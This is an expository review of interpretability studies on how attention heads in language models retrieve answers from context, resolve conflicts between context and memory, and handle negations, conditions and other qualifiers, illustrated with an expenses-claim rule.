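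"Non-literal" describes how the model has to find the answer better than how it has to produce it. NoLiMa assigns the names at random, so the model can learn that Yuki is the answer only from the name in the needle. If the needle puts "Yuki" before "Eiffel Tower", an early head can copy the name forward to the landmark's position. A later head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki" might then be copying the name stored there, even though the visible word is different. NoLiMa uses both orders, and the causal mask rules out this route when the landmark comes first.

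The best head's score on Wu and colleagues' copy-paste measure fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute this to heads attending to words other than the one the model generates, but the short answers may account for much of the drop. Wu and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the needle, so a head that copied "Yuki" perfectly from a 12-token needle would score only 0.08.

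### Disabling the heads that write the answer

Gema and colleagues selected heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families, using NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then disabled the top heads and tested the models on 800 other NoLiMa examples. Their version of mean ablation replaces a head's query with its average query. The head's attention then no longer depends on the content of the question, but the head still passes on information from the tokens it attends to.

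They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. The results for disabling 50 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3 8B were:

| How they selected the heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Same contrast, but with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Copy-paste score on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Copy-paste score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

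Disabling the top five LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.321, while disabling random heads never took it below 0.358. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, five of the six models scored close to zero, and Qwen3 32B fell to 0.077. The same heads also matter for literal retrieval, since disabling them reduced scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though by less than on NoLiMa.

The models could still recall facts and do simple arithmetic. Their accuracy stayed near normal when naming a city's country, answering well-known trivia or solving problems such as 47 + 23. The heads are therefore not necessary for producing answers in general. The arithmetic result also suggests that they aren't necessary for all reading, since the model has to use both numbers in the question. However, the prompts were short and the questions easy, so a model could have lost some ability and still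 answered correctly.

### Is the test circular?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them might make the answer wrong even if they retrieved nothing from the needle. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores. They describe these heads as supporting the correct answer mainly from text outside the needle. The models' NoLiMa scores hardly changed.

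This control is weaker than it looks. A head also gets a negative score if attending to the needle makes it lower the answer's logit, and disabling such a head should help the model. The bottom 50 may therefore include both helpful and harmful heads, whose effects could cancel out. A better control would use heads that strongly raise the answer's logit overall but get little of that effect from the needle.

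Results on other tasks are stronger evidence against the objection. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. BABILong includes questions about where an object ends up, such as where a football is after Daniel picks it up, drops it, picks it up again and goes to the kitchen. Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3 8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, while disabling random heads changed it by less than 0.05. If the LOCOS heads only made the names in NoLiMa more likely, disabling them should not have affected answers such as "kitchen".

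The LOCOS heads' advantage over copy-paste heads is less consistent in other models. Disabling the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In both Gemma models and OLMo, disabling the copy-paste heads lowered MuSiQue performance more, perhaps because multi-hop questions also need literal retrieval. On BABILong, disabling the copy-paste heads slightly improved performance in three models, whereas disabling the LOCOS heads reduced it in all six.

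### How much does the OV circuit add?

Besides using the OV circuit, LOCOS differs from the copy-paste score by comparing the needle with the rest of the text and by using the size of each contribution instead of only the position of the largest attention weight. The attention-only version in the table above keeps these two changes but replaces $\phi_j$ with $\alpha_j$. In Qwen3 8B, it accounts for about half of the gap between LOCOS and the better copy-paste selection. Adding the OV circuit accounts for the other half, as far as can be measured with scores that cannot fall below zero.

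The benefit of including the OV circuit varies across the other models. Disabling 50 heads chosen by LOCOS left Qwen3 32B with a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the attention-only version, but the two methods did similar damage in Qwen3 14B and OLMo. In Gemma 3 27B, the attention-only version did more damage once enough heads were disabled. With 20 heads disabled, it reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues did not compare LOCOS with QRHeads, which also use the size of the attention weights, so it's unclear whether LOCOS would outperform the best existing attention-based method.

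One possible reason for the reversal is that LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, ignoring what later layers do with its output. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that approximates the effect of the later layers. In Gemma 3 27B, this closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads but made the selection of heads worse when they disabled only a few. Indirect effects therefore don't fully explain the result, though a linear map can't capture everything that later feed-forward layers do.

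The same limitation would matter for Ana's question. One head might bring the exception to the final question mark, and another might bring the comparison of 12 with 20. A feed-forward layer could then combine them into "No", so neither head would need to write anything resembling "No". LOCOS could therefore give both heads a score near zero even if the answer depended on them.

Activation patching can detect such indirect effects. When Gema and colleagues used it to restore heads one at a time in a prompt without a usable needle, its top 10 heads included only 2 of LOCOS's top 10 in Qwen3 8B and 3 in Gemma 3 12B. Both methods selected mostly heads in late layers, but LOCOS also selected several in Gemma's first layer that patching did not. The direct effect of these first-layer heads may disappear in later layers, or they may work only as part of a group, in which case restoring them one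 at a time would miss them. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that the LOCOS heads are important as a group.

### Heads that read and heads that remember

A model can also answer from what it learned in training. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) separates in-context heads, which use the text, from parametric heads, which supply facts learned in training. The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

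Their method, AttnLRP, starts from the answer's logit and works backwards through the model. At each step, it divides the logit among the inputs that produced it. The share that reaches a head's output is the head's relevance. Unlike LOCOS, the method follows indirect routes through later layers, and it needs only one backward pass. They measured relevance in two settings. In the first, the text contained a false answer and the model repeated it. In the second, there was no text and the model recalled the true answer. With $R_h$ for the relevance of head $h$, they calculated

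$$D_h = \text{average } R_h(\text{answer from the text}) - \text{average } R_h(\text{answer from memory})$$

Kahardipraja and colleagues labelled the 100 heads with the highest values as in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest values as parametric heads. These labels alone don't show that the heads divide neatly into two groups, and they note that some heads in between have no exclusive role.

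Disabling the heads gives better evidence that in-context and parametric heads do different jobs. In Llama, disabling 20 in-context heads reduced accuracy on questions that came with a text about as much as disabling 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' score. Disabling the parametric heads hardly affected accuracy on these questions and slightly improved performance when the text contained a false answer, presumably because the model relied less on its memory. Disabling the heads had similar effects on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the researchers had not used to select them.

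The separation works less well in the other direction, since disabling in-context heads also harmed answers from memory, even when there was no text to consult. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question, so they split the relevance of each head's attention weights into the part on the question and the part on the answer in the text. They call heads with high relevance on the question task heads, and here define retrieval heads as those with high relevance on the answer's tokens. Task heads were most prominent in the middle layers and retrieval heads in later ones. This order matches Variengien and Winsor's finding that a model first assembles a request and then fetches the answer.

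### Testing what the heads carry

Kahardipraja and colleagues tested whether task heads carry the question by using function vectors, which are head outputs that can make a model perform a task when inserted into another prompt. They took the outputs of 40 task heads from a prompt containing a question, such as where someone was born, and inserted them at the end of another person's biography, which had no question after it. If the heads carry the question, the model should give the second person's birthplace.

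For parametric heads, they took outputs from a sentence about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else, to see whether the model would give the first person's details. For retrieval heads, they placed the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it. The table shows how often the model produced the expected words, as a percentage, with the result for random heads in brackets:

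| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert outputs of 40 task heads | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Insert outputs of 50 parametric heads | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Increase attention of 40 retrieval heads | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

The task heads evidently carry a usable representation of the question. This fits Quirke's results, where a task vector worked when the prompt left the task open but failed against an explicit request. But the task heads are not general-purpose. Those selected on questions did not make a model translate, and translation required a separate set of 15 heads.

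The retrieval result shows that these heads' OV circuits copy almost any words they attend to. The title was unrelated to the biography, so nothing else would have led the model to write it. But the researchers set the attention themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether the heads would attend to the right words on their own. The parametric result is much weaker, which suggests these heads hold only part of a remembered fact or depend on other components.

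Kahardipraja and colleagues also used the retrieval heads to trace where an answer came from. They calculated how strongly each head writes the answer token and trained a linear classifier to predict from this whether the token came from the text or from memory. Its AUC was 94 to 98 in the three models. To find the source within the text, they multiplied each head's attention map by its write strength and a learned weight, then summed the maps. The token with the highest total was the correct one 97% of the time in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 84% in Gemma. AttnLRP was more accurate, at 96 to 99%, but requires a backward pass.

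These scores are for answers that the model copies, so they don't show that the method could find the reasons for a derived answer such as Ana's.

### When the text and the model's memory disagree

A model should usually follow its prompt when facts have changed since its training, but it may do better to rely on what it learned in training when the prompt is false. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied conflicts between the two in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. A typical prompt redefines the iPhone as a Google product and ends with "iPhone was developed by" for the model to complete. GPT-2 gave the answer from the prompt in 96% of 10,000 examples, all about facts it could recall when the prompt didn't contradict them.

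The heads that favoured "Google" attended to that word in the text. But the two heads that most strongly favoured "Apple" also attended mainly to "Google". Each lowered the logit of "Google" by about 1.1 and did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Together, they accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution in favour of the remembered answer. With both disabled, GPT-2 gave the remembered answer 0.7% of the time, down from 4.1%.

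Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google", the text's answer, by five. The share of remembered answers rose from 4% to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to about 50%. In both models, increasing attention to the text's answer made the model less likely to give it. Kahardipraja and colleagues' scores would tend to miss this effect because they keep only positive relevance.

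Neither GPT-2's preference for the text nor the roles of individual heads generalise well. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but this varied a lot between model families. Further training after pretraining lowered the rate of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models. Rephrasing the question alone changed the rate by up to 95 points.

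Supporting detail had a more consistent effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the answer in the text more often. Some small models appeared to follow the text only because they had not memorized a conflicting answer. For example, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B recalled none of the book authors in the test.

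Even an irrelevant text can keep a model from using what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models failed to use their learned knowledge in over 60% of cases when a text came before the question, whether or not the text was relevant. The paper attributes this to attention heads that fail to retain information from the text and feed-forward layers that overwrite it with facts learned in training. But those faults would make a model fail to use the text, so they don't explain why an irrelevant text would keep it from using what it had learned.

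A head's effect can also reverse when the false claim is presented in a coherent passage instead of a single sentence. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) examines the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer when the false claim was one sentence. With a coherent passage, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 and 0.13. A label such as "memory head" may therefore hold only for the kind of prompt used to assign it.

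Combining interventions also gave uneven results. In the coherent passages, disabling the single best head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and disabling the best three raised it to 0.24. Disabling the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although disabling each of them alone had increased it. Li, Chen and Tong got better results by choosing only heads whose effect went in the same direction in every kind of conflict. They saved those heads' outputs in one run and added scaled copies in a second, so that changes to early heads didn't alter what the later ones contributed.

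Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, instead looked for a general signal that makes a model rely on the text or its memory. They compared the average activations for sentences that made a false claim about a place, such as putting Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas, with those for sentences that mentioned the Americas in an unrelated context. The difference was a vector that they could add at the false answer's position in other prompts.

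They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, because copying needed a vector only a tenth as strong and worked at more positions. Restoring recall worked only at the false answer's position and made the models' text less fluent, but it succeeded more often. In Gemma 2 2B, on a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts, the best setting for recall produced the remembered answer in 66% of cases, while the best setting for copying produced the text's answer in 34%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

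## What happens to a qualifying clause in the middle of a sentence?

A qualifying clause, such as the exception in the expenses rule, does not contain an answer the model can copy. The model has to determine what "except" covers and whether Ana's trip falls under the exception.

Ordinary facts are easier because their parts can simply add up. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give the example of a prompt that asks which country the Colosseum is in. "Colosseum" and "country" each raise the logit of "Italy" independently, and the sum is enough. A small variation on Ana's rule shows why a sum is not enough for a qualifier:

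| Rule | 12-kilometre trip | 30-kilometre trip |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may claim only for trips under 20 kilometres | Yes | No |
| Staff may claim except for trips under 20 kilometres | No | Yes |

Replacing "only" with "except" has to shift the answer towards "No" for the short trip and towards "Yes" for the long one. If every word added a fixed amount to the logit difference, the replacement would shift the answer in the same direction for both trips. So the model has to compute something that depends on the combination of qualifier and trip.

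### Models that react to "not" and still answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues studied the simplest qualifier, an explicit "not", in six base models of around 7 billion parameters. They worded each of 162 questions in four ways, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might begin "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", while the other has "not" in place of "indeed". They compared the logits of two answers, here "frog" and "dog", so guessing at random would be right half the time.

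They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the logit difference in the right direction. Suppose the logit of "dog" minus that of "frog" is −4.0 with "indeed" and −0.5 with "not". The model has reacted correctly to the negation, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But it still prefers "frog", so its answer is wrong. This happened very often (all figures are percentages except the layers):

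| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
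| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models can process negation but that something later overrides the result. High sensitivity alone is weak evidence for this. If "not" merely made a model less certain about everything, the gap between "frog" and "dog" would shrink and the pair would still count as sensitive. The researchers checked that the average shift was larger than for randomly chosen answer words, but random words have no systematic gap to shrink, so the check doesn't rule out a general loss of certainty.

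The last two columns are better evidence. The researchers let each token attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onwards. Idle heads mostly attend to the first token already. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. On the prompts without "not", the models had nearly reached their normal accuracy by that layer, so the disabled attention was adding little there. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut" heads, which respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" with or without "not" between them.

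The gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the gain. About a third of the negated answers stayed wrong, so the shortcut can't explain all the errors. The researchers refer to shortcut heads, but this experiment disables whole layers of attention at once, so it shows roughly where the harmful attention is and doesn't identify individual heads.

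An accuracy near 50% could also mean the models were guessing. To check this, Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo 2 at successive stages of its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off. Its sensitivity appeared early. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50% throughout, so OLMo 2 probably learned the association first and only partly learned to override it.

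### Following "not" through the layers

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues traced how the negation reaches the answer. Early attention layers move information about "not" to the phrase it negates, which the causal mask allows because "not" comes before the phrase. At the last token of that phrase, a simple classifier could tell negated from un-negated prompts almost perfectly by layer 4. This shows that the information has arrived, but not that the model uses it.

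Middle layers then carry a combined meaning to the end of the prompt. The researchers disabled attention at the final position in a few layers at a time. In Llama, disabling it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy. Disabling it in much later layers changed very little. When they instead inserted attention outputs from the matching un-negated prompt, the same middle layers had the largest effect.

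The researchers examined the output of the middle layers with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix as if it were the model's final vector. For a prompt about things that are not gases, the attention output promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for places not near the ocean it promoted "inland". None of these words appears in the prompt, so the heads are not just copying. These results are also the best evidence against the idea that "not" only makes the model less certain.

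Feed-forward layers from about 17 to 25 seem to turn the combined meaning into a particular answer, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers examined by hand about 50 sparse autoencoder features for each of about 20 prompts, and found features that clearly promoted suitable answers on 8 of the prompts. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

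### Building the opposite or suppressing the original

A model could handle "an animal that is not an amphibian" in two ways. It could raise the logits of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals, birds and so on, which they call construction. Earlier work on individual heads had mostly found suppression. For example, Ortu and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 that attended to "Google" and lowered its logit.

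Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check the tokens that attention promoted or demoted most strongly in layers 10 to 18. In over 80% of examples, at least one promoted token fitted the negated phrase. In over 30%, at least one demoted token was related to the original phrase, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". They conclude that models both construct the negated meaning and suppress the original one, but rely more on construction.

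The comparison probably exaggerates construction's lead over suppression. The checker looked at the top ten promoted tokens in each of nine layers, so each example had 90 chances to count. Almost any place outside Asia also counts as evidence for constructing "not in Asia", whereas only words about Asia count as evidence for suppressing it. Both seem to happen, since evidence for each peaks at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage. It is less certain which contributes more to the answer. To find out, researchers would have to remove each contribution separately and measure the loss.

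Suppression may matter more when the qualifier is an instruction. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine models not to mention a certain word and measured how likely the word became. They also disabled heads one at a time in a model with over 1,000 of them, and found that 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rise in the forbidden word's probability. The heads that lowered the probability most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17, so the heads that lowered it tended to come slightly earlier, as with "not an amphibian".

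Their measure cannot separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of mentioning the word at all. They compared the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of filler text, and any recently mentioned word is likely to become more probable for a while. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares the instruction with a plain mention, but it measures how well the concept can be recovered from the model's internal vectors. Recovery worked best after a plain mention, somewhat less well after an instruction to suppress the concept, and far less well when the concept was absent. The instruction therefore weakens the concept without removing it, so a late head could still pick it up, as a shortcut would require.

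### Individual heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, did trace negation to particular heads, in GPT-2 small. They built 12,000 pairs of sentences with and without a negation, and compared the probability of the same target word $t$ in both:

$$\text{score} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

Their choice to count a positive score as a failure to understand the negation is hard to accept. If the target after "Paris is the capital of" is "France", a model that understands "not" should make "France" less likely in the negated sentence, which gives a positive score. By their count GPT-2 failed on 100% of the sentences about capitals, but the same result could mean that it responded sensibly to "not" every time.

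The researchers then took activations from the affirmative sentence and inserted them into the negated one. The effects were concentrated in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12 layers, above all in head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4. Disabling the most influential heads raised the score, and inserting their affirmative outputs raised it further, while disabling random heads made almost no difference.

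Al Mofael and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a drift towards the affirmative meaning. But they altered only the negated run, so by their formula a higher score means that the target word became less likely after the negation. Inserting the affirmative outputs would then have pushed the model away from the affirmative answer. On xNot360, a separate set of 360 sentence pairs, disabling the heads instead lowered the average score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755.

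The study is reasonable evidence that a few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 affect its predictions after a negation in simple templates, but it isn't good evidence about what those heads contribute. Zhou and colleagues give a fairly clear account of what attention writes but don't list the heads that write it.

### Which words does the qualifier limit?

A model that detects a negation must also determine its scope, the words that it affects. This is difficult in the expenses rule because the exception ends at "20 kilometres", but the words after it, "if they apply within 30 days", limit the earlier "may claim". If a model extended the exception to the end of the sentence, it would treat short trips as excluded only for staff who apply in time.

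Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, separated the two abilities using sentences from product and other reviews. They showed each model ten solved examples and then asked it either to give the negation word or to mark the words in its scope. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a simple heuristic for comparison:

| Task | GPT-J 6B | Qwen3 4B | Heuristic |
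|---|---|---|---|
| Give the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the words in its scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give only the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |

Qwen3 did better at copying out the scope of a negation than at naming the negation word, so scope was not always harder to find. But both models did badly when asked where the scope ended, even though the answer is a single word. If they reliably represented the scope, we would expect the output format to matter much less.

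Yanaka and Yamamoto also tried to capture each task in a vector taken from the model's activations. Some of these were function vectors, which are built from the outputs of selected heads. The researchers added each vector to a prompt without examples and tested it on sentences that the model had got right with examples. For finding the negation word, this reproduced about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. For finding the negation's scope, it reproduced half at most, and sometimes none. The outputs of a few heads can evidently encode the task of finding a negation, but the vectors captured the scope task much less well. Scope may be harder partly because the model has to produce several words in a row from one fixed vector.

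### Testing a condition and choosing the answer

When a sentence contains a condition such as "if they apply within 30 days", the model has to judge whether the condition holds and then choose the answer that follows. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) separated these steps in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. Their main rule was to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. The model received eight solved examples and then a new number.

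They then patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Suppose the original prompt has the number 8, so that the condition is true and the answer is "dog". The three prompts that supply the patch are designed so that the truth of the condition and the answer word can come apart:

| Source of the patch | Condition in the source | Answer in the source | Result if the layer carries the condition | Result if the layer carries the answer word |
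|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Answers swapped, number 8 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Answers swapped, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma 3 4B, patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. The source in the second row never changed the answer to "cat", and the source in the third row did so at least 97% of the time. One layer later the pattern reversed, and patches followed the answer word. Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in six languages. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met the criterion they had set in advance and one narrowly missed it. The pattern also held for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

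This layer seems to hold a verdict, "the condition is true" or "the condition is false", but it might hold the number itself. If a patch carried "3" into the original prompt, the later layers could apply the original rule to 3 and produce "cat", as in the table. The researchers found that patching the number's own position had its greatest effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. This shows when the information left that position, but not whether it left as a number or as a verdict. They did find a direction that separated true from false and recovered 67% of the effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. A more decisive test, which they mention but did not run, would patch between rules with different thresholds. The number 6 fails "greater than 7" but passes "greater than 5", so the answer would show whether the patch had moved the number or the verdict.

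The mechanism for choosing the answer word generalized much less well. The researchers trained a direction in the residual stream to swap "dog" and "cat". It worked almost perfectly on new prompts, but in at most 1.3% of cases when the answers were "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, the direction learned in English still swapped "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it was specific to those two words but not to the language of the rule.

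Thavarasa and Sukumar also patched groups of heads in the later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, patching three heads reproduced 80% of the effect of patching all the heads in those layers. Nearly the same heads mattered whether the source prompt had a different number or had the answers swapped, so there was no sign of separate heads for applying the rule's "then" and "otherwise". In Gemma 3 12B, patching all the late heads recovered only 9% of the effect, while patching ten selected heads recovered 58%, presumably because some of the other heads had the opposite effect.

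There is some evidence about the role of individual heads in the judgement itself. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a small number of heads whose queries encode a test to apply to the items of a list. The researchers could extract the test from one prompt and apply it to a different list, even one in another format or language. If a list of ten trips in an expenses file were followed by the question "Which were under 20 kilometres?", such a head would encode "under 20 kilometres" in its query and attend to the trips that fit.

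Sharma and colleagues also found cases where the model checks each item against the condition while processing it and stores the result as a flag at that item's position. The mask allows this only if the condition comes before the item. It does in Ana's prompt, so "12" could carry a flag for "under the limit" before the model reaches the question mark. The strong effect at the number's position in Gemma fits this second strategy.

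*MemFail*, a benchmark by Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), places conditions in short essays, for instance that a character called Sylas draws elaborate maps only after finishing a negotiation. The question then describes a situation in which the condition may or may not hold. A harder version spreads the behaviour, the condition and the link between them over three separate sentences. Garg and colleagues designed the benchmark to test memory systems, which may store "Sylas draws elaborate maps" and drop the condition when they summarise. That failure happens before any head can attend to the condition, so the benchmark as it stands provides little evidence about attention. But its pairs of situations would suit patching experiments on a model given the whole essay.

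### Modifiers and asides

Some qualifiers settle what a word means rather than reversing a statement. "Lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched two small models, Pythia 14M and Pythia 410M, for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun back to the word that settles its meaning. They also tested whether the models' vectors for a noun differed between sentences in the way people judged its meanings to differ.

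In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 stood out. One gave the modifier an average attention weight of 0.76. But when the researchers put "sort of" between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", because it had largely been attending to whatever word came just before the noun. The other head still attended to "friendly". Neither head generally attended to the relevant word when that word was a verb or another noun. The 410M model had several heads that attended to the relevant word in all of these cases.

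The more general heads were also less necessary. Rivière and Trott replaced the query and key matrices of the selected heads with zeros. In the 14M model, this removed a larger share of the model's ability to separate the meanings than disabling other heads in the same layer did, by about 21 percentage points averaged over training. In the 410M model, the extra loss was tiny and disappeared by the last layer, which best matched people's judgements. Other heads probably supply the same information.

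The researchers had to leave out sentences where the decisive words come later, as in "broke the promise", because the mask stops "broke" from attending to "promise".

A clause can also lose influence because it stands outside the main statement. In "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous", "who likes pasta" is an appositive relative clause, a remark added to a sentence that would be complete without it. Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested whether models treat such remarks as less important. They had ten models write replies to "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous" separately, then measured which replies the same model assigned a higher probability after the full sentence.

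The models preferred replies about the main clause. This could be because it comes later in the sentence, so Kim and Misra compared the results with those for "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where neither part is an aside. The preference for the later part was weaker in that sentence. Instruction-tuned models preferred the main clause more strongly than base models did, but model size made no notable difference. The preference shrank when the reply began with "Hey, wait a minute", a phrase people use to respond to a side remark.

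These results concern what a model tends to write about, and a model might still use an aside when a question depends on it. The exception in Ana's rule is also not an aside, despite its commas, because deleting it changes who can claim. The finding would apply more directly if the file contained "Ana, who travelled 12 kilometres, applied within a week", because the distance that decides the claim would then be in an appositive clause. No one has shown whether heads attend less to such a clause or whether later layers make less use of the heads' output.

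### Riddles with one detail changed

Familiar wording can also lead much larger models to overlook a small change that alters the answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. The answer to "What is full of holes and can still hold water?" is a sponge, but adding "not" before "full" makes a bucket a correct answer. Another riddle changes "a fly without wings" to "a fly with wings", so the answer is simply a fly.

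Across nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy was 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The models differed greatly, with Gemini 3.1 Pro getting about 91% of the altered riddles right and Claude Opus 4.6 about 30%. None of them used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them notice the change.

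Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could do this for a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the real version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one.

The pattern resembles the shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog", because a strong association determines the answer even though the text contains a word that should block it. But the study looked only at answers, so we don't know whether the models never used "not" or attended to it and then lost its effect in later processing. Some altered riddles also change more than a qualifier, for example by giving three girls three umbrellas instead of one, so the overall scores don't measure only how models handle small words.

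### Where the head-level evidence stops

For most qualifiers, nobody has identified the heads that do the work:

| Qualifier | Most detailed evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" before a category | Whole attention layers | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
| "Not", "never", "can't" in short templates | Individual heads, but their role is unclear | GPT-2 small |
| "Do not mention" a word | Individual heads, disabled one at a time | One model with over 1,000 heads |
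| "If" with "otherwise" | Residual stream for the condition, groups of heads for the answer word | Gemma 3, Qwen3 8B |
| A test applied to a list | Individual heads | Several language models |
| A modifier before an ambiguous noun | Individual heads | Pythia 14M and 410M |
| "Only if" in an essay | Answers, and the memories stored and retrieved | Memory systems |
| Appositive clauses | Probabilities of replies only | Ten Llama and Qwen models |
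| "Except", "unless" | None in these studies | – |

Zhou and colleagues also limit their account to explicit markers such as "not" and leave out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". Each of their prompts is a single short sentence, and Thavarasa and Sukumar tested conditional rules with solved examples right before the question. A qualifier in a long contract may be thousands of tokens from the question, so its position may matter as well as its meaning. It may also refer to a definition several pages earlier, and a head would then need more than the clause itself.

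### A hypothesis about the travel claim

If the findings on "not" and on conditional rules carry over to "except", the model could reach Ana's answer as follows:

1. Early layers move information about "except" to the end of the clause, at "kilometres" or the comma after it.
2. At "12", or soon after it, the model compares the distance with the limit and stores the result.
3. Middle layers bring both to the final question mark and combine them into something like "this trip is excluded".
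4. Slightly later heads attend to "may claim" and push towards "Yes".

The last step would explain how a model could process the exception correctly and still answer wrongly. The rule's word order makes this error easy because the causal mask keeps "may claim" from attending to the exception that follows, so the phrase remains an unqualified permission in every layer. In "not an amphibian", the negation comes first, so attention can carry it to "amphibian" before any later head reads that word.

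Researchers could test each step by patching:

| Experiment | Expected result if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|
| In early layers, swap the vectors at "kilometres" and the next comma between the "except" and "even" versions | The answer moves towards that of the other version |
| Define two code words for "allowed" and "refused" at the start, then patch from a prompt where they are swapped | Middle layers carry the judgement, and later layers carry the code word |
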